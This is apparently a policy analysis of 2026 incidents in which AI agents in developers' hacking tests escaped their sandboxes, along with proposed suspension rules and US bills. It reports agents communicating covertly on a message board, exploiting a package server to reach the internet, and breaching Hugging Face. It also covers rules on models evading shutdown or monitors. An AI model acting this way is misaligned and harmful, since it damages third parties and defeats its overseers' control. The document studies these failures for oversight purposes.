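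OpenAI is now writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. Its technical report of 26 August says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and the accompanying post of the same date goes slightly further, saying they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

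OpenAI's explanation fits the signals in May better than the alert of 27 June. The responders that day already knew about the message board, but the leaders who dealt with the compromise eight days later did not know about it. Better detection alone would not have solved this, because the people who had the information either did not see its importance or did not pass it on.

Even halting the hacking tests in June might not have been enough. The research model had trained while the message board and internet access were available, and OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply during one of the training runs that produced it. The signals in May were therefore a reason to pause training, the most disruptive level of pause. It is understandable that nobody did, because the signals were only some odd notes and a few cases of forbidden internet access. Anthropic's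 February decision suggests that acting early can cause fairly little delay, since it set training back three days.

### What the record shows about voluntary pauses

Anthropic stopped its tests the same day it suspected that its models had reached outsiders' systems, and OpenAI blocked ExploitGym the same day it suspected that its agents had reached Hugging Face's. But OpenAI's block came about eight weeks after one of its teams first saw warning signs and 23 days after the alert of 27 June. OpenAI had good reasons to stop on those occasions too, but nothing required the people who saw the signals to act on them.

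The pauses also disrupted training enough to be taken seriously. OpenAI delayed its largest training run, and Anthropic did without its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called OpenAI's pause a positive sign, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. She argued that a pause should last until a developer meets a safety standard, however long that takes. The case-by-case restarts were closer to her proposal than a reader might assume from the two-week figure.

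However, a developer's voluntary pause does not bind anyone else. AISI's test of GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 went wrong between 25 and 28 July, after both developers had suspended tests of their own. Anthropic did not announce its breaches until 30 July. A pause limited to pre-release models also might not have covered Mythos 5, which some partners already had. AISI might have reconsidered its test if the companies had immediately explained their pauses to every evaluator using their models with reduced safeguards.

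No outside body is known to have approved any of the restarts. An internal group of safety leaders and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board reviewed OpenAI's repairs. The outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research had to leave the planned repairs out of their investigation, and METR's agreement with Anthropic became public only after cyber evaluations had resumed. To prevent OpenAI's restart on 7 July, an outside reviewer would have needed the May and June records and the power to delay the restart.

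Commercial pressure may cut future pauses short. According to The Next Web, Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine but said its length and strength would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify. OpenAI is preparing to go public, and a company that pauses alone gives its competitors time to catch up. Anthropic has called for the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for slowing down together.

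## Compulsory suspension: precedents and the case for and against

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to stop testing and when to start again. Airlines and nuclear plant operators often cannot, because a regulator can halt their operations or their operating licence specifies when they must stop. The closest precedent for halting research is the US government's three-year pause in funding certain virus experiments. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from the market, but did not order it to stop testing them.

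### Aviation: directives and groundings

The FAA usually responds to a dangerous aircraft by issuing an airworthiness directive, a binding instruction to inspect or repair a type of aircraft or to change how crews fly it. The agency must first find that an unsafe condition exists and is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. In an emergency it can skip public consultation, and the directive binds operators as soon as they receive it.

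A directive can ground aircraft for a short time and for a narrow reason. The day after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the FAA ordered airlines to ground about 171 similar aircraft until each was inspected. It approved an inspection procedure on 24 January, and each aircraft could return to service once it had passed.

A directive can also do too little. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. According to Business Jet Traveler, the FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November warning that a faulty sensor could cause an automated system to force the aircraft into a dive. It told airlines to revise their instructions to pilots but let the aircraft keep flying with the same software. In December an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a permanent fix, the fleet might suffer about 15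 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed, in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

The FAA initially stood by the Boeing 737 MAX while regulators in dozens of countries grounded it, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019). It grounded the aircraft on 13 March, the day Boeing recommended doing so. The order, FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), relies on a statute that lets the agency's head issue immediate orders in a safety emergency. The FAA had not established what caused either crash. It acted on wreckage and satellite tracking that showed "some similarities" between the two crashes, and therefore a possible shared cause.

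The order covered every 737 MAX flown by a US airline or in US territory. It had no end date, but the FAA would lift it when it was no longer necessary to address the emergency. Anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court. The FAA could still permit flights without passengers for repairs, storage and testing, since Boeing needed to fly a new design to show it was safe. A suspended AI model raises the same problem, because investigators and engineers need to run it.

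The 737 MAX grounding lasted 20 months. According to the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2022), operators of the existing US fleet had to make the required corrections, carry out maintenance and train their pilots before flying the aircraft again. The FAA also had its own inspectors certify each newly built aircraft, a job it had previously delegated in part to Boeing. The FAA's administrator expressed complete confidence in the result, but Flying reports that victims' families criticised the review and the agency's alleged closeness to Boeing.

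### Nuclear power: limits set in advance

A nuclear operator knows in advance what will force it to shut down, because its licence includes technical specifications that set safety limits on measurements such as temperature and pressure. Under US federal regulations (eCFR), an operator that exceeds a safety limit must shut down the reactor, notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and review the cause. It may not restart until the NRC authorises it. The NRC does not have to show that an accident was likely.

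The specifications also contain a milder rule, the limiting condition for operation, which Lochbaum (2013) describes in *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5* as a minimum performance level. If a backup generator fails, for example, the operator typically has a fixed time to repair it and must shut down the reactor if it cannot. Once the equipment works, the operator can normally restart without the NRC's permission. AI testing could use a similar division, in which the developer manages a short stop when a safeguard weakens, but an outside body decides whether testing can restart after a barrier has failed.

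Shutting down is not always safer. In a review of the shutdown rules, the NRC noted that the shutdown process may depend on the equipment that has failed. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) let operators of nuclear fuel reprocessing plants stop only the affected part of the process, and did not require them to stop even that part if doing so would make the plant less safe.

The NRC can also supervise a restart when no safety limit has been exceeded. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the coolant. The NRC barred the plant from restarting without its approval, had a special panel check the repairs and the plant's management, and allowed the restart two years later. In late 2001, however, its staff had drafted an order to shut the plant down for inspection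 by the end of the year, then accepted the owner's proposal to wait until mid-February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that the cost to the owner had strongly influenced that decision.

### The pause on virus research

In the summer of 2014, US government laboratories disclosed a series of accidents. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and it had shipped a flu sample contaminated with a deadly bird flu strain. Staff on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) campus found forgotten vials of smallpox. Nobody fell ill, and none of the accidents involved experiments meant to make a virus more dangerous. But scientists were already arguing about whether such experiments could start a pandemic, and the accidents strengthened the critics' case.

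On 17 October the White House announced a pause in new federal funding for research reasonably expected to make influenza or the coronaviruses SARS and MERS more harmful, or more transmissible through the air between mammals. The government needed no new law because it was just declining to pay. For the same reason, it could only ask privately funded researchers to stop.

The pause initially halted 21 projects. Funding agencies could exempt work that was urgently needed for public health or national security, and NIH eventually let 10 of the projects continue, including work on mice for testing MERS treatments. This suggests that the original definition covered much research that was too useful to stop.

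NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, after 38 months. By then the government had commissioned a long study of risks and benefits, taken advice from an expert board and adopted a review process for future proposals. Reviewers would ask, among other things, whether a safer method could answer the same question and whether the laboratory could do the work safely. The restart depended on the government setting up this process, so no laboratory could have ended the pause by fixing its own faults.

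The rules were still vague in 2023, when the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the health department had not properly explained when researchers could "reasonably" anticipate creating a more dangerous virus. A halt on AI tests that "might" reach outsiders would be vague in the same way. Withholding funding would have little effect on OpenAI or Anthropic, which pay for their own tests, though it could stop tests by a public body such as AISI.

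### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 2 June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between the government and AI developers and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it withdrew both models for everyone. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the system that has since emerged de facto licensing, and notes that the administration has not published its framework or made clear which models it covers.

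The two sides disagreed about the evidence. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal framework plausible but calls the order a "standardless" letter based on contested technical facts.

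Other lawyers doubt that the law covers the order. The department relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, but, as an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes, the order restricted foreign nationals of every country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the department had long held that using software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

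The restrictions ended in as improvised a way as they began. On 26 June the department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 but left the limits on Fable 5 in place, according to Fortune (2026). Four days later it lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports.

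This halted the models' availability, but Anthropic's American staff could still run both, with or without safeguards, and could have continued every hacking test. Its foreign employees could not, at least until the department exempted them for Mythos 5 on 26 June. The company might have needed some of them to fix the problem. AISI, as a foreign body, would presumably also have needed a licence to test Mythos 5, but the controls ended 25 days before its July test began.

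The government's influence over OpenAI was just as lopsided. Officials had a say in when customers could use GPT-5.6 but, as far as anyone has reported, not in whether OpenAI should resume its hacking tests. OpenAI had limited the model's first release at the administration's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI had resumed the tests on 7 July, and its agents reached the internet from the rebuilt test environment on the day of the Axios report.

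| Halt | Legal power | Evidence | Scope | Length | Restart test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency airworthiness directive, 2024 | FAA safety regulations | Unsafe condition likely in other aircraft of the same design | About 171 aircraft | About three weeks for the first to return | Each aircraft passes inspection |
| Boeing 737 MAX grounding | Statute on emergency orders | Possible shared cause of two crashes | The whole type, except repair and test flights | 20 months | Corrected design, maintenance and pilot training |
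| Nuclear safety limit | Operating licence and NRC regulation | A measurement beyond the limit | The reactor | No fixed length | Review of the cause, then NRC authorisation |
| Virus-research pause | Control of federal funding | A general judgement of risk | 21 projects, 10 later exempted | 38 months | A new review process for proposals |
| Order against Anthropic | Export-control law; disputed | A reported way around safeguards; severity disputed | Foreign nationals' access; in practice, all users | 18 days | No known standard; ended after security commitments |

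### The argument for compulsory suspension

Neither the California law nor the EU's AI Act gives an authority a clear power to halt a developer's internal hacking tests. The argument for creating one has four premises:

1. Tests with reduced safeguards can harm people who never agreed to take part.
2. The developer gains from continuing while outsiders bear much of the harm, so it will sometimes continue when it should stop.
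3. A halt prevents more harm than it causes.
4. An authority can judge when testing may safely resume.

The events of 2026 support the claims about harm and incentives fairly well. People who accept these claims can still oppose compulsory suspension if they expect halts to backfire or do not trust an authority to end them sensibly.

### Harm to outsiders and the developer's incentives

A sceptic can accept that tests have harmed outsiders and still think the danger is small. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in only six of 141,006 runs, and the 2026 breaches caused no known injuries. A misconfiguration that the companies could correct caused those six break-ins, so past rates may not predict future ones.

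But a low rate per run is not very reassuring when developers run so many tests. At the rate Anthropic first found, 100,000 runs would produce about four with a break-in. AISI's rate was far higher, with misconduct in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic says that cyber evaluations favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. The breaches also had different causes: an unknown software flaw at OpenAI, a wrong setting at Irregular, and internet access that AISI had allowed on purpose. Correcting each mistake afterwards is worthwhile but doesn't show that the next environment is sound.

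Developers often have good reason to stop once they suspect that their models have attacked somebody else. They have reputations to protect and may face lawsuits, and both developers did pause voluntarily, though it was a considerable sacrifice. They have less incentive earlier, when the only visible damage is to their own server and a delay would hold up research. OpenAI restarted in that situation on 7 July. Its staff may have believed in good faith that the repair was good enough, but it did not protect Hugging Face.

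More worryingly, compulsory suspension might make developers less willing to look for breaches. If finding a breach automatically stops a company's tests, the company that monitors most carefully will have to stop most often. A duty to monitor tests and search old records would only partly offset this. Keeping suspensions short when a developer reports promptly and the cause is simple would also help, as would much heavier consequences for hiding a breach.

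### Whether a halt does more good than harm

Suspending tests stops developers from learning what their models can do. If a company can still release a model or let its staff use it during the suspension, the suspension may increase the danger, because people would be using a model whose abilities are unknown. Keeping the model inside the company is not a safe alternative, since OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

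The law could address this by making release and wider internal use depend on completed tests. A developer would then gain nothing by skipping the suspended tests, and would have a strong reason to repair its test environment quickly. But an authority able to stop a test could also delay a product, perhaps for reasons unrelated to safety, and the events of June make that worry hard to dismiss. Staff would need an exception, like the FAA's for repair flights, to run the model while investigating the breach. Models already on sale should normally stay available, since customers may depend on them, unless the breach reveals a danger in the released version too.

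Halting fewer tests would also reduce the loss. A suspension could apply only to tests with a possible path to the internet, including paths the developer does not know about. A developer could still ask a model questions about hacking or set it exercises on an isolated machine. The developer's belief that a machine is isolated should not be enough for an exemption. Both Anthropic and OpenAI would have qualified on that basis, since Anthropic believed its test machines were offline and OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct connection, only a server that could fetch software from outside. The exemption should go only to an environment that somebody has checked and that has no link to any machine with its own outside connection.

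Developers may argue that a narrow fix is enough, and sometimes it is. Disconnecting Irregular's machines from the internet would have prevented all four of Anthropic's breaches. At OpenAI, however, blocking one flaw left others in the same server, much as the FAA's directive of November 2018 left the faulty software in the 737 MAX. The people making a fix often cannot tell whether it is enough. A reasonable rule would accept a narrow fix once the developer knows the cause and somebody has tried hard to get around the fix and failed.

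The objection about rivals is strongest against long or broad halts. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), published by Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the June restrictions were hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. That is a good argument against withdrawing a model to keep a capability out of foreign hands. It is a much weaker argument against suspending a faulty test, because the suspension protects the people the developer might harm, whatever its competitors do.

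A company facing a suspension of several months might move its tests to a contractor abroad, so the suspension should apply to the model as well as the test environment. Applying the same rules to every developer would reduce the competitive disadvantage of losing time, but a halt after a particular breach would still mainly affect one company. That seems acceptable for a halt of days or a few weeks to keep agents out of other people's systems. But a halt as long as the virus-research pause would give developers in other countries ample time to catch up, and justifying it would require much stronger evidence of danger.

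### Whether an authority can judge the restart

Few officials have secured a hacking test for a frontier model. AISI, one of the most experienced government testing bodies, ran a test that went wrong in July. Expertise also does not guarantee good judgement. The FAA had plenty of engineers when it let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash, and the NRC's staff understood the danger at Davis-Besse well enough to draft a shutdown order, which the agency did not issue.

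To make the authority's task easier, the developer should have to show that its environment is safe. Officials would then not have to design the repair or prove that it will fail. They can judge the results of an attack on the environment more easily than the environment's design, and they can hire outside testers to carry out the attack. But somebody in the authority must be able to recognise a weak test, such as an attack by an older model or one that stopped after an hour.

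The law also has to specify what happens if the authority is slow. If a suspension lapses on a fixed date, a dangerous test can resume before an understaffed office has reviewed it, but a suspension that lasts until the authority approves a restart can stop a company's research for months. The nuclear rule for safety limits requires approval before restart, which is better suited to a failed barrier. A deadline for a written decision, with quick access to a court if the authority misses it, would limit the damage to the developer.

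A government could also use the power against companies it dislikes. The R Street Institute criticised the June order for having no published criteria and for singling out a disfavoured firm. The Center for American Progress accepts that Congress may need to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, but wants mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also supported a power to block dangerous releases, with protection against political favouritism, according to Rozenshtein.

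An automatic trigger, like a reactor's safety limit, offers some of that protection because officials do not choose which company to stop. They would still decide whether and when it could restart. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, wants "well-defined government response capabilities" in place before the next major incident. The events of June are a good reason to agree, since officials who lack a suitable power may stretch another power to cover the case.

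### A suspension on 5 July

If the law had required an automatic suspension whenever an intruder took administrator control of a system separating a hacking test from the internet, the suspension would have applied from 19:50 UTC on 5 July, when OpenAI opened a security incident over its package server. OpenAI would not have needed to know that the intruder was one of its own agents for the rule to apply.

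At a minimum, the suspension would have covered ExploitGym and every other cyber evaluation that used the server. That might have been too narrow, because training runs also used the server, and agents in training were the first to try to get out through it, in May. OpenAI's published timeline also shows agents exchanging messages on a second copy of the server from 17 June, so halting only the work on the compromised machine would have left them a way to communicate. The three failed attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July came before cyber evaluations resumed, which suggests that other work was still using the rebuilt server.

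Stopping all that training would have been expensive. OpenAI could instead have cut the training runs off from the server, but that would have made some tasks impossible, and impossible tasks had led agents to look for a way out. OpenAI would therefore have had to withdraw those tasks too.

To restart on 7 July, OpenAI should have had to show:

- who or what had controlled the server since 26 June, and what it had done there;
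- whether earlier alerts involving the server had the same source;
- that a model as capable as those under test could not get past the rebuilt server when told to try, under close supervision and with no real internet connection behind it;
- that monitoring would detect and stop a run that got out anyway.

OpenAI had much of the information for the first two items. On 27 June its responders had traced the network scanning to agents using the server to exchange messages. Anyone required to explain the compromise of 5 July would have had a strong reason to look up that alert. The explanation would also have made the repair look less adequate. Blocking one flaw may be enough against a stranger who has lost access, but these agents were about to resume the same unsolvable tasks beside the same server.

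The test attack would plausibly have revealed the flaw used on 8 July, though this is less certain. The agents reached the internet less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, although nobody had asked them to attack it. They exploited further unknown flaws in the same software on 9 and 13 July. Finding any of these flaws would have shown that the server was not a reliable barrier, but a review on paper would probably have missed them all.

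A small supervised exercise might have missed the flaw, because hundreds of agents sharing their discoveries may find more and because a model that finds a way out might not report it. Patching the first flaw and restarting would also have left the other flaws in place. The safer condition was to give the tests no access to the server, which would have made it unnecessary to find the flaw beforehand. OpenAI did this after the breach, when it removed the server from its research sandboxes.

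A fixed 72-hour halt would have achieved little by itself. It would have ended on the evening of 8 July, and if OpenAI had then resumed testing with the same repairs, the agents might well have escaped a day or two later than they did. With the four conditions attached, the tests would probably have stayed suspended past 13 July, and the attack on Hugging Face would not have happened when it did. OpenAI would have lost some weeks of research on a model it never meant to sell. The launch of GPT-5.6 might also have been delayed if it had depended on unfinished hacking tests.

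## What the proposed laws would require

As of early December 2026, no US law gave an official clear power to stop a hacking test after a breach. Members of the House of Representatives introduced three relevant bills in June and July. They had drafted much of the text before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, and the bills' treatment of testing reflects that. OpenAI and Anthropic have since made their own proposals.

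### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July. It covers companies that offer others an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing, and that earn at least $500 million a year from such systems. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through the cyber defence agency CISA, would require them to maintain the technical ability to shut their models down. They would also have 15 days from becoming aware of a "covered incident" to report it. There are four kinds:

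- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a model's unintended conduct causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- a model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by altering safety restrictions without permission.

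These events count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". That exclusion probably removes the main breaches of 2026, because OpenAI's ExploitGym runs and Anthropic's capture-the-flag exercises were structured testing on any ordinary reading. One could argue otherwise, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment" and agents running code on Hugging Face's machines had plainly left one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company could say that the term covers whatever its agents did during a test, wherever they did it.

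The sponsors probably did not intend this result. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion (Virtualization Review, 2026). Lieu and Moran cited the breach as an example of the danger when they introduced the bill. A week later, according to Lieu's office, he told CNBC that Congress should pass the bill that year because models were already hacking other companies. Adding one sentence to end the exclusion once a model affects a system outside the test would make the bill consistent with that argument.

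The exclusion is less likely to cover training, which is not obviously testing. By 26 May, agents in OpenAI's training runs had reached the internet against the company's intentions. If that counted as altering a safety restriction, OpenAI would have had to report it by 10 June. The bill could therefore have required OpenAI to report this early warning but not the attack that followed.

The secretary of homeland security may order any proportionate action, up to a complete shutdown, after determining that a covered incident has occurred. An order can stop a model from running at all, so it could halt internal tests as well as public access. The company must preserve the model and its records, and the department must verify that the company has complied. The penalty for violating an order can reach $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations.

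The bill has almost no provisions for restarting after a shutdown order. An order has no time limit, and the secretary need not state what would end it. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the request is denied if the secretary does not answer within five days. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. After those deadlines, the bill provides no procedure for a company to show that it has fixed the problem, even if it fixed its sandbox in the third month of a shutdown.

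### The FRONTIER Act

The main competing bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. It takes most of its definitions from California's SB 53, including the threshold of 10^26 computing operations and the four kinds of critical safety incident. Unlike SB 53, it counts a loss of control or unauthorised access to a model's weights as an incident even if no one is killed or injured. That change would probably have made the Hugging Face breach reportable.

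A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident to a new under secretary for AI security in the Department of Commerce. The period would start when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. This starting point is well chosen because a company could not postpone the deadline by failing to connect facts its staff already had. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the LessWrong forum, notes that an earlier draft allowed 15 days. Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day.

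The bill does not define "loss of control", so it is unclear whether the term covers an agent that attacks the wrong company because it shares a name with the target. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raised this problem in June about a proposed framework that also used the term "critical safety incident". It drew a comparison with CIRCIA, the federal cyber reporting law, which still lacked a settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it.

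The computing cut-off could matter even more. According to Anthropic, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it, and the FRONTIER Act lets officials raise the cut-off but not lower it. If training methods keep becoming more efficient, the law could fail to cover dangerous models, and only Congress could lower the cut-off to include them.

The secretary of commerce could suspend all or part of the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Hacking tests would almost certainly count as development or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, renewable on a new finding. Each order would have to state the criteria for lifting it and describe any corrective action that would remove the risk. The secretary would have to lift the order once the company met those criteria, and answer a request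 to lift it within 14 days. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones could lead to prison.

These restart rules are the most careful of any proposal. Their main weakness is that an order lapses if officials do nothing, so a company could resume work in an environment that nobody had checked.

The bar for an order is also much higher than the bar for a report, because an order requires a catastrophic risk, defined on the same scale as in SB 53, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The word "imminent" restricts orders less than it seems to, since the bill defines it as "present or impending", and a risk can be present long before any harm is close. To issue an order on 5 July, officials would still have had to argue that a compromised research server could lead to harm on that scale. *Congress moves at tech pace* complains that the bill lets the government see a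 lot but act only on large events.

### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Moran had introduced another bill in June, before the July breaches. His *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) covers the widest range of model behaviour of the three bills. It would require a report when a model tries to evade oversight, deceive its evaluators, circumvent safeguards or gain unauthorised access to systems. It would also require reports of certain dangerous capabilities, including hacking. The Commerce Department would decide which models and developers to cover, using capability or other thresholds, so a very capable model trained with little computing power could be covered.

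A developer would have to report within seven days of knowing or reasonably believing that reportable activity had occurred, or sooner if the danger is ongoing. The Commerce Department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most urgent reports within 48 hours. Moran described the bill as an early-warning mechanism, according to PYMNTS.

The exception for testing is narrow. It covers behaviour that arises solely because an evaluation was designed to produce it, and only if the model is not yet in production use and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in production. An attack on an outside company would be very unlikely to qualify. The odd notes and internet access in May would also be very unlikely to qualify, because they occurred in training.

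The bill also covers near misses in which serious harm was likely and only luck or somebody else's conduct prevented it. Hong Kong's air accident investigators use a similar test, but under the bill the harm must pose a serious risk to national security or public safety.

Commerce could demand records and fine a company up to $2 million a day for failing to report, but the bill gives it no power to suspend a test. The bill would also bar prosecutors, plaintiffs and regulators from using a report against the company that filed it, although they could still use evidence they obtain independently. This protection is generous because it applies even if the company has not fixed the fault.

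### OpenAI's amendments to SB 53

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for potential serious incidents and strengthen their cybersecurity throughout development. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major laboratory to call for changes to the law.

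OpenAI's narrow definition of a serious incident covers conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This closely matches the Hugging Face breach, and the word "could" would bring in some failed attempts. The definition leaves out damage to a developer's own systems, such as the compromise OpenAI found on 5 July. It also seems to leave out the deletion of data, deception of members of the public and false police tips. OpenAI did not ask California for a power to halt tests, as far as press accounts show.

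The request came ten days before the state legislature's 2026 deadline for passing bills, so any amendment would probably have to wait for the next session.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Independent evaluators, whom developers could pay, would assess models periodically and report any such risk to Commerce within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.

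Commerce would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

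A judge would protect better against political abuse than a cabinet secretary, and June's export-control order gives Anthropic good reason to want that protection. But a court that examines the technical evidence from scratch is likely to need far longer than the roughly two days between the compromise on 5 July and the agents' escape.

Hashim is very critical of the rest of the draft, but considers its provisions on company security and containment failures better than those in the FRONTIER Act. These provisions are the most relevant to hacking tests, and it would be a pity to lose them in the argument over the rest.

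### The proposals applied to three breaches

The table shows how each proposal would have applied if it had been in force in July. Deadlines for the Hugging Face attack run from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its models to it. Those for the three Anthropic break-ins run from 24 July, when Anthropic identified them. Those for the test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) run from 3 August, when AISI told OpenAI. The entry for OpenAI's amendments is based on the assumption that SB 53's 15-day deadline would stay the same.

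| Proposal | Hugging Face | Anthropic's misconfigured sandbox | AISI's test | Could anyone have ordered a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably no report; 4 August if the testing exclusion did not apply | Probably no report; otherwise 8 August | Probably no report; otherwise 18 August | Homeland Security, but only after a covered incident |
| FRONTIER Act | Report by 23 July, as a loss of control | Arguable; 27 July if the models were above the computing cut-off | Arguable; 6 August | Commerce, if it found an imminent catastrophic risk; doubtful in all three cases |
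| AI Incident Reporting Act | Report by 27 July | Probably a report, by 31 July | Probably a report, by 10 August | No |
| OpenAI's SB 53 amendments | Report by 4 August | Report by 8 August where confidential data was at risk, if above the cut-off | Doubtful | No |
| Anthropic's draft | No known deadline for developers | No known deadline for developers | No known deadline for developers | A federal court, at Commerce's request; unlikely in all three cases |

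Most of these reports to the authorities would have covered events that were already public. OpenAI went public on 21 July, Anthropic on 30 July and AISI on 4 August. Only the FRONTIER Act's deadline for Anthropic would have fallen before the announcement, by three days.

The alert of 27 June, about agents getting into other parts of OpenAI's network, better shows what the bills could achieve. The incident appears to count as an attempt to gain unauthorised access under the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would have required OpenAI to report it by 4 July. The FRONTIER Act would have required a report by 30 June if the incident counted as a loss of control. Both deadlines fall before the agents escaped on 8 July. Even without the testing exclusion, the Kill Switch Act's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, in the middle of the attack.

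An early report would have helped only if someone at Commerce had the power to act on it within about a week. The bill most likely to have led to that report would not let Commerce stop the test, and the FRONTIER Act would let it do so only for a much more serious danger.

### What the bills leave out

The reporting duties in the three House bills do not require a developer to tell the affected party. Hugging Face would have had to rely on the Commerce Department to pass the information on. The bills also place no duties on contractors that build test environments, such as Irregular, or on foreign public bodies such as AISI.

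The proposals also do little about breaches that nobody has noticed. The FRONTIER Act would make large developers publish how they identify critical safety incidents, and OpenAI's amendments would require monitoring during tests. Neither would require developers to search old records, which is how Anthropic found its breaches.

Researchers have proposed ways to fill some of these gaps. METR has called for independent investigators who can run the models and examine their training data. The House bills contain no close equivalent, although the Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security demand documents and testimony. In August, LawAI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, held an event on how policymakers might respond to containment failures. By then, Meta had also announced such a failure.

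### Why companies now ask for rules

OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it became law and now wants it strengthened. The simplest explanation is that the breach changed the company's view, or at least made its old position hard to defend. OpenAI may also have strategic motives. It gives up little by accepting a duty to report the sort of event it has already disclosed, and the same duty would bind competitors that have disclosed nothing. Proposing the amendment also lets OpenAI suggest how to define a reportable event, though lawmakers can accept the proposal and still write a broader definition.

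Anthropic's position has changed less than its critics suggest. It supported SB 53, and in June it called for binding regulation that went beyond transparency, according to Quartz (2026). But it has been wary of broad reporting duties. In 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark criticised a draft of New York's RAISE Act, saying that its unclear definition of a safety incident and 72-hour reporting deadline could lead to needless reports that distracted from real problems.

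Hashim thinks the October draft reads like the work of a company trying to protect itself from a capricious government that has targeted it. That is probably right, and it explains the court requirement better than any safety rationale does. After the backlash, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, promised to revise the wording on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

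### Whether federal law should override state law

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on AI developers to report incidents, disclose catastrophic risks or undergo audits. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. Obernolte's office argues that a uniform standard prevents a patchwork of state rules. This is a reasonable aim for incident reports, because duplicate filings are a burden. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue over violations, so the states would keep some influence.

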